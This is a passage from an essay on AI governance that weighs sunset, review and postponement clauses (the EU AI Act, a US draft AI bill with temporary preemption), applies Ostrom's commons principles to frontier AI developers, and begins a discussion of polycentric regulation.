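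Winter and Bullock rely on oversight by Congress and the White House to address the remaining risk. That is little protection if the abuse comes from the White House. On June 29, the Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The commission handles much of American technology regulation, and a reader commenting on Bullock's article expects the ruling to make it very hard to build an expert staff there.

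The Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, another interview with Bullock, discusses the suspicion that the strategy is convenient for industry. Companies accepted the basic idea of the Biden administration's reporting rule, which may mean that the rule was well designed or that it would not have constrained them much.

The strategy also lacks a decision point: Winter and Bullock mention rules that take effect when a condition is met, but name no condition that would end the period of restraint. Officials could therefore keep building capacity indefinitely, just as agencies kept building river models instead of testing them. Congress could fix this by attaching a trigger to the most irreversible step. For example, if government evaluators found that a model without safeguards could help a novice make a biological weapon, its developer would have to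 keep the weights private until an independent panel had reviewed the finding. The developer could still offer the model on its own servers with safeguards, and the panel could lift the restriction if it found that the evaluators were wrong.

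## Sunset and review clauses

Winter and Bullock would hold back most AI rules for now, but they set no date for ending the restraint. Legislatures often write end dates into laws. A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. A review clause requires evaluation at set times but leaves the law in force. Lawmakers can also postpone the date a law starts to apply, or let officials amend parts of it.

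### Who has to act

These four devices matter most when politicians cannot agree, because each has a different default.

| Device | What happens if nobody acts | Who must act to prevent that | Who gains from deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The rule ends | Its supporters, who need a new majority | Its opponents |
| Mandatory review | The rule continues | Its critics, who need a majority to change it | Its supporters |
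| Delegated power to amend | The rule continues in its current form | The officials who hold the power | Whoever prefers the current form |
| Postponed application | The rule starts on the set date | Its opponents, who need a majority to delay or repeal it | Its supporters |

The US Senate shows how much the default can matter. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, in which a minority blocks a vote by prolonging debate. This means 41 senators can protect a permanent law from repeal, while a law with an expiry date needs 60 votes to be renewed. A law with 50 supporters would therefore last indefinitely if it were permanent but end if it had an expiry date, even if no senator changed position.

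Drafters can combine the devices. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend its compute threshold and its list of high-risk uses by delegated act. An amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within a few months. The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024, but it then renews for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects, so deadlock would extend the power.

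### Temporary laws in practice

Jacob Gersen, an American law professor, argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that a law with an expiry date can be the better choice when lawmakers face a newly recognized risk. They can act on what they know, watch the results and legislate again with better information. A temporary law may also be easier to pass because its opponents have less to lose, although Congress must repeat the work of legislating to keep the law.

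In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law, which put expiry dates on state agencies so that the legislature had to review each one before renewing it. Within about five years 36 American states had a similar law, but by 1990 about a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs. The reviews took legislators a lot of time, and most of the agencies that closed were minor, such as boards that licensed small occupations.

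Texas kept its sunset law and has the strongest record. A commission of legislators and members of the public, with its own professional staff, reviews most agencies about every 12 years. Since 1977 the legislature has abolished or merged more than 80 agencies after these reviews. It also changes many of the agencies it keeps. These changes are probably the more important result, because few people want to abolish an environmental regulator, for example, but many can name something it does badly.

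Even in Texas, politicians have used the deadlines for unrelated purposes. The deadlines have also put the licensing of doctors and plumbers at risk when nobody in the disputes had decided to end it. In 2017 the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up a bill extending several agencies, including the state medical board, to force a special session on a bill restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. Legislators extended the agencies in the special session, but the bathroom bill failed. In 2019 the legislature adjourned without renewing the board that licenses plumbers, and the governor kept it running with emergency powers from a hurricane two years earlier.

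Surveillance law shows the opposite danger, routine renewal. Weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which set 16 surveillance powers to expire on December 31, 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two new expiry dates. Between 2009 and 2011 it extended the remaining two powers four times. The National Security Agency used one of them, Section 215, as its legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, which the public learned only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents.

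At the next deadline, in June 2015, the two powers lapsed for about a day, and Congress restored them only in a law that ended the agency's bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020 after the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal. The expiry dates were as binding in 2011 as in 2015, but by 2015 legislators and voters knew what the power was being used for. An expiry date guarantees a vote, but legislators also need someone to give them evidence of how the power is being used.

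### Programs that seek new evidence

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, found very few US federal programs that had both committed in advance to reconsider a rule and made a systematic effort to produce new facts for that decision. They began with a 1996 summary of how nearly 40 agencies had responded when President George H. W. Bush ordered them to re-examine their rules in 90 days. They then asked lawyers and officials for more examples and added government-wide reforms, which gave them 32 candidates, mostly in environmental, health and safety regulation.

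More than half dropped out because McCray and colleagues could not confirm that the agency had carried out the plan or changed anything of substance. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some of the remaining programs changed rules without gathering new evidence. Others gathered evidence without changing rules, such as the highway safety agency's studies of its own past regulations. Five programs met both conditions:

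- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews its health standards for six air pollutants. Congress requires a review every five years.
- The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and recommends changes to the Federal Aviation Administration.
- The Food and Drug Administration watches for side effects after a drug goes on sale. McCray and colleagues call this a weak version, because busy doctors have little reason to report them.
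- Scientific panels update the recommended daily amounts of nutrients for people.
- Similar panels update the nutritional requirements for about 30 species of animals.

The sample was informal, so 5 in 32 is not a reliable success rate. But the small number still suggests that success was rare, because McCray and colleagues had looked hard for examples and every administration from Carter to Clinton had ordered agencies to review old rules.

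In all five programs, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide on the rule. Congress made the Transportation Safety Board independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners had failed in flight and critics charged that the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House had resisted the board's recommendations. McCray and colleagues also found that the push for planned adaptation came from outside the agencies. Officials told them they were reluctant because a company may resist complying with a rule that could soon disappear, a regulator that changes its mind looks weak, and there is little money to re-examine old rules when new ones are waiting. Outside groups do not press for reviews either. McCray and colleagues suspect that companies prefer a poor rule to a changing one, and that public-interest groups expect to lose if they have to fight the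 same battle repeatedly.

The best example is the EPA's rule on particulate matter, or airborne soot and dust. Congress paid for a ten-year research program to inform the coming reviews. Scientists learned that the smallest particles do the most harm, and the agency narrowed its measure from all suspended particles to those under 10 micrometers, and later to those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues argue that the scheduled reviews encouraged this research, because there is little reason to pay for studies of a question the government considers closed. The agency has often missed its five-year deadline, and some reviews began only after lawsuits and court orders. The review requirement had an effect partly because, unlike the delta smelt plan, it was in a statute that citizens could enforce. Funding also mattered, and the nutrition panels' reviews became irregular when they lost their regular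 funding.

### Reviews in EU digital law

EU lawmakers now schedule reviews almost routinely. Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, scored eight digital laws that the EU adopted between 2022 and 2024 against 14 criteria, which cover how regulators monitor a law's effects, what prompts a revision, how the revision happens and whether anyone is responsible for learning from experience. The laws include the Digital Services Act on online platforms, the Chips Act on semiconductors and the AI Act. The table combines Schrepel's main findings, most of them from *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*.

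| Feature | How many of the eight laws have it |
|---|---|
| Scheduled reviews | Nearly all, usually every three to five years |
| A duty to collect data on the law's effects | Six |
| Reports that computers can process | Two |
| Defined indicators of how the law is performing | Two, the Chips Act and the AI Act |
| Real-time access to company data | One, the Digital Services Act, and only for the largest platforms |
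| A right for anyone except the Commission to start a revision | None |

Six of the laws also qualify their reviews with phrases such as "where appropriate", which leave the Commission free to do little.

The AI Act's review provisions are better than most. It has yearly and four-yearly reviews, and its indicators include the resources of national authorities, the penalties they impose and the number of companies entering the market. A board of national representatives can also recommend amendments. Article 7 lets the Commission add high-risk uses to the list. It also lets the Commission remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall, so Schrepel's complaint that the Commission cannot remove uses is mistaken.

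Schrepel proposes several changes:

- Each law would separate its essential principles, which only the legislature could change, from technical details that officials could update quickly.
- Member states with at least 35 percent of the EU's population could demand a review.
- Some reviews would start automatically when an indicator crossed a threshold.
- Technical annexes would come up for review every year, operational rules every three years and the core of the law every five. At each review, the regulator would have to propose a change or give reasons for keeping the rule.
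- A public log would record what prompted each change and the evidence behind it.

The duty to give reasons is the most useful of these, because it would cost little and leave a record that courts and legislators could check. The case for constant real-time monitoring is weaker, because regulators would need staff to interpret the data and many AI harms do not appear in a company's data stream. Schrepel also concedes that monitoring cannot detect companies that were never started or products that were never built because of a rule. Regulators can only estimate those losses, for instance by comparing countries or asking investors about abandoned projects.

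The 14 criteria describe what the laws require. Schrepel did not test whether laws that score well on them improve faster, but the AI Act has since provided one real case.

### Postponing the AI Act

The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. By late 2025 European standards bodies were well behind on the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, and many member states had not set up their authorities. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, the rules would apply some months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, or on a fixed final date if that came sooner. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates only. The amendment is now in force, and the rules will apply from December 2, 2027, or from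 August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

This was quick compared with the three years the EU took to pass the AI Act. The original deadline helped, since the rules would have taken effect without standards if the EU's institutions had failed to agree. Parliament and the Council also removed the condition that would have let the Commission decide when the standards were ready. They gave up some flexibility, but companies got a date they can plan for, which the Commission cannot extend alone.

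The episode is less encouraging as a test of learning. The amendment did not result from the Act's annual reviews, and it could not draw on evidence about whether the high-risk rules protect people, because those rules had never applied. The Commission had learned that Europe was not ready for them. That is a legitimate reason to wait, but postponement also rewards delay, since governments and companies that prepared late got more time and those that prepared on schedule gained nothing. Another postponement in 2027 would be hard to distinguish from a decision not to regulate.

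### The Great American AI Act

In the United States, the dispute over expiry dates is mainly about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the draft would do the following:

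- Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.
- Private auditors, licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would check these developers.
- Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatened imminent death or serious injury.
- Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.
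- CAISI would get a basis in law and an authorized budget of $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.
- States could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. They could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, and apply their general laws.

The ban on state laws would expire three years after enactment. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the transparency and audit duties would expire after three years too.

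If Congress then failed to act, the federal duties, the ban on state laws and CAISI's authorized funding would all end at about the same time. Preempted state laws could normally apply again, because preemption makes a law unenforceable without repealing it. California's SB 53 could therefore apply again, but developers elsewhere might face no frontier safety law until their states passed one. States could reduce this gap by passing laws in advance that take effect on the day preemption ends.

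Under this arrangement, developers would lose a single national standard and safety groups would lose audits if the law expired. If only the audit duties expired and the ban on state laws stayed, developers would have a strong reason to let the duties lapse. If only the ban expired, states could add their own rules to the federal ones, and safety groups would have less need for a new deal. It is therefore sensible for the draft to match the dates, although at the deadline each side could still threaten to let everything lapse, as Patrick did with the Texas agencies.

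The draft is weaker on evidence. The official summary lists a report on federal rules that hold AI back, but no evaluation of the effects of preemption. The audit system would also start slowly. If CAISI needed a year to license auditors and the first audits took another year, Congress would have about a year of results when it had to decide on renewal.

Obernolte presents the draft as a clear federal framework that would protect Americans and keep the country ahead in AI, while Trahan describes it as real accountability that would not smother innovation. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a ceiling (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic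 risk but also opposed preemption. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* questions where development ends and deployment begins, which would determine which state laws survive. The White House has been skeptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

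In July the same six sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from the draft. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Trahan's office mentions no expiry date for this ban. If the ban is permanent, deadlock in Congress would favor whoever is content with the federal rules, however outdated they become.

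The FRONTIER Act puts short limits on emergency powers. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the department could suspend it. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on a fresh finding. Requiring the official who wants to keep the restriction to justify it makes sense because a government could use this power to punish a company it dislikes. But 90 days may be too short if the flaw takes a year to fix, since the government would have to make its case about four times.

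The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The official in charge could raise that threshold by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. The threshold would therefore become less effective as algorithms improve, and only Congress could correct it. The same official would also write the rules, receive the incident reports and license the auditors, whereas the five programs that McCray and colleagues found all kept fact-finding separate from rule-making.

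Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One of them has the same main elements as the FRONTIER Act. Any bill Congress has not passed by early January will lapse with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

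### When an expiry date is worth having

The main argument for expiry dates is that legislatures rarely reopen a law unless forced to. Critics mainly object that lobbyists are usually the people best prepared for the next vote. In *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), the law professor Rebecca Kysar argued that temporary tax breaks let politicians collect support from the same beneficiaries each time a break comes up for renewal. Congress introduced a temporary tax credit for corporate research in 1981 and renewed it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Although the credit nearly always survived, companies could not be sure of it when planning long projects.

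An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that a new rule is good and worth 10 a year, and a 30 percent chance that it is bad and costs 10 a year. If the rule is permanent, Congress repeals a bad one only 20 percent of the time. If the rule expires, Congress renews a good one 85 percent of the time and a bad one 40 percent of the time. After the expiry date, the expected yearly value is:

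- permanent rule: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.6
- expiring rule: 0.7 × 0.85 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 10 = 4.75

The two rules are worth almost the same, and small changes in the assumptions reverse their order. If the rule has only a 50 percent chance of being good, the expiring rule is worth 2.25 and the permanent one 1, so an expiry date is more valuable when lawmakers know less. If renewal is so routine that Congress renews 70 percent of bad rules, the value of the expiring rule in the original example falls to 3.85. If a good rule is worth 30 a year because it prevents very large harms, the permanent rule is better, at 18.6 against 16.65, because losing a good rule by accident would do so much harm.

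On these numbers, different AI rules seem to need different devices. Expiry dates suit preemption, emergency orders and bans that rest on thin evidence, because the harm from letting them lapse is usually limited and someone with a strong interest in renewal will make the case for it. A duty to secure model weights or to test for help with biological weapons should not disappear because of a filibuster. Such duties are safer in a permanent law with scheduled reviews, an independent body to gather the evidence and a power to tighten or loosen the details. Officials may neglect the reviews, as the EPA did, so the statute should let citizens sue when officials miss a deadline.

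## Self-governance of shared resources, and whether AI is one

Expiry dates, reviews and triggers all depend on a government to write the rules. Some fishers, herders and farmers have made their own rules and followed them for generations. Several recent proposals would have the people who build and use AI do the same, which makes sense only if some part of AI resembles the resources those groups share.

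### Hardin's tragedy and Ostrom's reply

A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, a pasture or an aquifer, is one that is hard to keep people from using, and whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it but bears only part of the damage to the grass, so every herder keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought only private ownership or government control could prevent this.

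Many groups have prevented the overuse of a shared resource without government control or private ownership, as Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) with cases that include Swiss pastures and Spanish irrigation canals. The book's first chapter, *Reflections on the commons*, restates Hardin's story as a game between two herders. If both limit their herds, each earns 10. If both overgraze, each earns nothing. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. Each herder therefore earns 1 more by overgrazing, whatever the other does, so both overgraze and earn nothing.

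An official could change the game with fines, but only by identifying overgrazers accurately enough. Suppose the fine is 2 and the official judges each herder correctly with probability r. A herder who overgrazes pays 2r on average, and one who holds back pays 2(1 − r) because the official sometimes errs. Holding back is better only if the difference, 2r − 2(1 − r), exceeds the gain of 1 from overgrazing, so r must be above 0.75. If the official is right 70 percent of the time, the herders still overgraze and also pay fines, which leaves them worse off than before. Herders who see one another's animals every day may judge more accurately than an official.

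*Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) compares irrigation systems in Nepal, where donors had replaced some farmers' canals of mud, stone and trees with government systems of concrete and steel. At the far end of the canals, where the water arrives last, farmers used their land for the equivalent of 2.4 growing seasons a year in 97 self-run systems and 1.8 in 21 government systems. The gap remained after allowing for system size, slope, farmers' incomes and other water sources. Some of the gap may still arise because farmers abandon canals that don't work, and researchers then cannot count them.

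### A shared aquifer in Los Angeles

Ostrom wrote her doctoral thesis on the West Basin, an aquifer on the coast of Los Angeles County. By the 1940s, cities, water companies and refineries were pumping so much that seawater was seeping in. No user gained by cutting back alone, because others would take the water and steady pumping strengthened a user's legal claim to it.

In 1945 two water companies and the city of Torrance sued hundreds of other pumpers so that a court would settle everyone's rights. The court asked a state agency to study the basin, and in 1952 the agency put the safe yield at about 30,000 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic meters). Users would have had to cut their pumping by about two-thirds. They refused, and negotiated smaller cuts in an interim agreement that would bind nobody until the holders of 80 percent of the rights had signed. That condition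 protected the first signers from restraining themselves while everyone else kept pumping. The agreement took effect in 1955, and in 1961 the court approved a permanent settlement, which worked as follows:

- Each user got a fixed share of a total of about 64,000 acre-feet a year, and could sell or lease it.
- A watermaster, at first the state water department, checked the pumping records and published every user's total each year.
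- A user who took up to 10 percent too much had to take that much less the next year. Anyone who went further could end up in court.

Violations were rare. The city of Hawthorne refused to sign and kept pumping, but lost in court. The shares added up to more than the natural yield, so users also backed a district that taxed pumping and bought imported water to refill the aquifer. A line of injection wells along the coast held back seawater.

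The water users wrote the rules, but the government supplied the facts, the court and the power to tax. The users could also buy imported water instead of pumping, whereas an AI developer that holds back a model has no comparable substitute.

### Eight principles, and whether AI developers meet them

Ostrom compared institutions that lasted with ones that failed and drew out eight design principles. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) later collected cases that illustrate them. Applying the principles to frontier AI means treating the few companies that train the most capable models as the users, and public safety and trust as what they could ruin for one another.

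1. Clear boundaries. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. Villagers who keep outsiders off their fishing grounds benefit from their own restraint. Frontier developers meet this in part. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, and compute thresholds identify most of them, but they have no way to keep a newcomer out.

2. Fit to local conditions, with benefits in proportion to contributions. In Huayncotas, in the Peruvian Andes, each farmer helps maintain the canals according to how much land he or she irrigates. In Dhulikhel, in Nepal, the municipality banned villagers from taking anything from a forest, even fallen twigs, and compliance was very low. Developers do not meet this principle, because one that spends months on extra tests bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with its rivals.

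3. A say for those affected. Most people whom the rules bind can help to change them. Developers meet this among themselves, since they write their own safety policies. Everyone else has a say only through governments, and people in countries without a frontier developer have very little.

4. Accountable monitors. In Nepal's Jylachitti forest, households paid and supervised the guards. In Dhulikhel the local authorities paid them, and overcutting was becoming a problem. AI developers arguably meet this principle too well. Outside testers depend on them for access, so the testers already have reason to please them. Villagers lose if their guards are lax, whereas a developer in a hurry may gain from lax testers.

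5. Graduated penalties. A first or minor offense costs little, as in the West Basin, and repeated ones cost more. Developers have no such penalties for one another, and their voluntary commitments carry none.

6. Cheap and quick dispute resolution. On Chilika Lake in India, traditional fishing communities and newcomers had no working way to settle their claims, and in 1999 the conflict ended in the shooting of four people. Developers do not meet this principle either. The Frontier Model Forum, which several of them founded in 2023, exists to share safety research and does not judge complaints between members.

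7. Freedom to organize. Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India all nationalized forests that villages had managed, then employed too few foresters to enforce the new rules, which left the forests open to anyone. Governments mostly let AI developers set their own standards. But competition law limits what they can promise one another, because a pact among a few dominant companies to delay their products looks like a cartel. They meet this one in part.

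8. Nested levels. Farmers on one branch of a canal run that branch, and a larger body runs the whole canal. Company policies for AI sit below state, national and European law, but no body covers all frontier developers, including the Chinese ones. This too is partial.

### How good the evidence is

Cox and colleagues searched for work published after Ostrom's book and coded 91 studies for how far they supported the principles, from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. The nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33, so most of the criticism came from argument rather than fieldwork. The coders also recorded whether each principle was present in 77 individual cases and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. They split three of the principles in two.

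| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear user boundaries | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear resource boundaries | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| A say for those affected | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors exist | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors accountable to users | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
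| Graduated penalties | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Dispute resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Freedom to organize | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested levels | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Every principle is associated with success, although the association is only marginally significant for nested levels. The clearest associations are for accountable monitors and for benefits that match contributions. In frontier AI, benefits do not match contributions, and monitors are accountable only in a way that defeats the purpose of that principle.

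The figures probably overstate the effect. No row covers more than 63 of the 77 cases because coders left a principle blank when a case study did not mention it. Scholars are more likely to look for a principle if they think it matters. When the coders disagreed with a study's interpretation of its evidence, they used the study's interpretation. All three coders worked at Indiana University, where Ostrom was based, and she commented on the manuscript. The counts also do not establish that following the principles causes success. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 Indian forests in which those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hire guards when a forest is already in trouble. A community whose members trust each other may also find it easier to follow the principles and to save its fishery.

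Ostrom limited the theory's scope from the start. *Reflections on the commons* covers only renewable resources within one country, used by 50 to 15,000 people who depend heavily on them. It excludes cases where users can do major harm to outsiders or form a cartel. Frontier AI falls outside nearly all of these limits. Ostrom also did not choose her cases at random. In 1999, she and her colleagues added that global commons are harder to govern, partly because change comes too fast for old lessons to apply, treaties need every government's consent, and there is "only one globe with which to experiment".

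### Which parts of AI are commons

Economists sort goods by whether it is easy to stop people from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others. Both are true of a private good, such as a loaf of bread. A club good, such as a subscription film service, is easy to restrict, but one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Common-pool resources and public goods are both hard to restrict. Use depletes a common-pool resource but not a public good, such as a weather forecast on the radio.

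| Part of AI | Easy to keep others out? | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Model on its developer's servers | Yes | Only by occupying computers | Club good |
| Published model weights | No | No | Public good |
| Training data from the open web | Partly | Copying doesn't, but it can shrink the supply | Public good that needs upkeep |
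| Public trust in AI | No | Yes, through misconduct | Common-pool resource |
| Safety from catastrophe | No | No | Public good |

Training data is the hardest to classify. Copying web pages does not remove them, but site owners who object may block later copying, and AI-generated text may lower the quality of the text that remains available. Computing power becomes a commons only when it is pooled, as the United States and the European Union do with public supercomputers for researchers. The users then have to divide machine time much as farmers divide water, except that officials, rather than the users, write the rules.

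Of the resources AI developers share, public trust is the most like Hardin's pasture. A developer that cuts corners keeps the profit, but a resulting scandal can bring strict rules or a boycott on all developers. American nuclear utilities faced a similar shared risk after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams inspect and grade each plant, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. The utilities had good reason to be strict with one another because an accident at one plant could have closed them all. But they mostly did not compete for customers, and a federal regulator could shut a plant if the institute failed. AI developers compete fiercely, and few governments have comparable power over them.

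Safety from catastrophe is a public good. The second chapter of Ostrom's book, *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, explains that public goods and common-pool resources share the problem of free-riding, because people benefit whether or not they contribute. Only common-pool resources can be overused. Quotas like the West Basin's therefore make no sense for safety, since enjoying it doesn't use it up. But developers can fail to contribute to it, and one failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

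Ostrom and colleagues argue that letting many communities try their own rules does not make any one of them less likely to fail, but makes a region-wide disaster much less likely. Suppose ten villages each have an independent 10 percent chance of ruining their own forest. The chance that all ten forests are lost is 1 in 10 billion. But if ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that reaches everyone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Even if nine became perfectly safe, the tenth would still leave a 10 percent chance. Restraint by most users can save a fishery, but preventing such a catastrophe requires restraint from every developer. Economists call this kind of safety a weakest-link good.

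### The 2026 taxonomy

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* is the most systematic attempt to apply Ostrom's principles to AI. It divides AI into five layers (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) and crosses them with the eight principles, which gives a grid of 40 cells. It then places ten kinds of institution on the grid, among them:

- data cooperatives, whose members own and license their pooled data
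- federated learning consortia, in which hospitals, for example, train a shared model without exchanging patient records
- public computing programs
- open collaborations such as BigScience, which built the 176-billion-parameter language model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and released it in 2022
- energy cooperatives

The data layer has the most developed institutions, and the energy layer scores lowest. Of the features scored, graduated penalties are the weakest, because most AI commons can only expel a member who breaks the rules. The paper also lists five ways these projects fail: companies label closed systems open, projects depend on the few owners of large computing clusters, some members free-ride, competing at the frontier takes too much energy, and collective decision-making becomes a burden. Its main claim is that institutions last when they pool several layers, since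 a group that shares only data still has to rent its computers. That is plausible, but the scores are the paper's own judgments, and most of the institutions are too young to show whether they last.

The definition of a commons covers any resource that degrades in some way without upkeep. A set of test questions counts because someone has to replace the ones that leak into training data. By that standard, most public goods are commons too. Such a broad definition does little harm if the aim is to organize upkeep, but it hides the difference between a resource that people use up and a danger that one company can release, and the grid has no layer for safety from catastrophe.

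Community control works best where the group is small and has a direct stake. *AI as commons* (Kostakis and Tympas, 2025) describes Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand. With the community's consent, the broadcaster collected 310 hours of recordings from 2,500 people in ten days and trained its own model to help revive the Māori language. It also wrote a license to stop others from using the data against the community. Most of Ostrom's conditions hold here, since the people who gave the recordings would suffer from their misuse. Kostakis and Tympas conclude that community-controlled AI is already viable and want public money, shared computing and legal recognition for it. They are right about specialized models like this one, but even many such projects would not slow a frontier developer, because none of them has authority over it.

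### When the people harmed are not the users

Self-governance depends on rule-makers suffering the effects of bad rules, as farmers do when they drain their own canal and go hungry. In Hardin's other example, a factory owner sees no reason not to pollute the stream beside the factory, and the neighbors downstream are harmed. Ostrom excluded such cases, and many of the harms people fear from AI would likewise fall on people other than those who cause them.

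Suppose, as an invented example, that developers cooperate perfectly and earn 10 in total from a risky practice, which they will agree to stop once they expect to lose more than that from it. If they bore all the damage, as fishers nearly do, they would stop when the expected damage passed 10. If they bear 2 percent of it, they will continue until it reaches 500. Their agreement would be stable, fair among themselves and well monitored, but it would still permit 50 times too much expected harm. Developers would also suffer in a global catastrophe, but this gives them reason for care only in proportion to their own potential losses, and each may believe that a rival will take the risk anyway.

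Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, is more hopeful after testing Ostrom's principles on global resources and the risks of emerging technologies. He rejects only the first principle, because drawing boundaries around a climate or its users is meaningless, and thinks most of the others still apply with changes. Monitors, for example, must be independent of the users. He also adds investment in science, public deliberation informed by it, planned revision of the rules, and a mix of institutions. But he notes that companies able to push the costs onto others have little reason to write protective rules, and that people mostly can't learn from experience when the damage is permanent.

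Legal liability can narrow the gap. If courts made developers pay for half of the damage, those in the example would stop at 20 instead of 500. This works for fraud or faulty medical advice, where victims can sue and companies can pay, but it fails for a catastrophe, because no company can pay out more than it owns. People at risk of a catastrophe need a direct say, for example through a public regulator that can forbid a practice even when every developer has agreed to it.

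## Several regulators at once

Several public regulators can govern AI at once. California and the European Union already regulate frontier developers, New York is about to, and Congress is deciding whether to stop the states from doing so. Polycentric governance is the main theory of when several regulators do better than one.

### What makes a system polycentric

Vincent Ostrom's *The Meaning of American Federalism* (1991) reprints the 1961 essay on metropolitan government that he wrote with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren. They defined a polycentric system as one with many formally independent centers of decision-making. The centers form a system only to the extent that they take one another into account, by competing, cooperating or having someone settle their conflicts. Whether a particular set of governments does this is a question of fact.

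The definition rules out three similar arrangements:

- Fragmentation: many authorities act with little regard for one another. Two states might demand reports on the same AI incident and never compare them.
- Simple decentralization: a central government hands some of its powers to local offices and can take them back. In a polycentric system, the centers hold power in their own right.
- Regulatory competition: governments adjust their rules to attract companies or residents. This can happen within a polycentric system, but the system also needs cooperation and a way to resolve disputes.

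### Four claimed benefits

When there are several authorities, their boundaries can match different problems. Much of the pollution behind Pasadena's severe smog came from outside the city. Counties in southern California set up air pollution districts, and when these also proved too small, the state took on a larger role. Matching boundaries to problems therefore depends on someone having the power to create or enlarge an authority. A school district is large enough to decide how its pupils use AI tutors, but no single country can stop published model weights from spreading.

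Authorities can also learn from one another's rules, but only if the rules differ, the authorities measure results in the same way, and officials look at the results.

If one regulator fails, another may catch the problem, but only if it has a separate source of information. Suppose each of two regulators misses 20 percent of a developer's violations. If their misses are independent, only 4 percent of violations escape both. But suppose both rely on the developer's own test reports, which leave out 15 percent of the violations. Each may still miss 20 percent, but about 15 percent now escape both, so the second regulator adds little.

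Finally, a company that wants weaker rules has to win over several regulators instead of one. This protects the public only if each regulator has its own budget and legal authority. If a federal agency can cancel state rules, the company needs to capture only that agency. Small regulators may also be easier to capture, because one large employer can dominate a town's politics.

### Whether American states learn from one another

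In *States as Policy Laboratories*, Craig Volden (2006) studied the children's health insurance programs that states designed after Congress offered them money in 1997. States were more likely to copy programs that had reduced the share of poor children without insurance, so officials responded to results.

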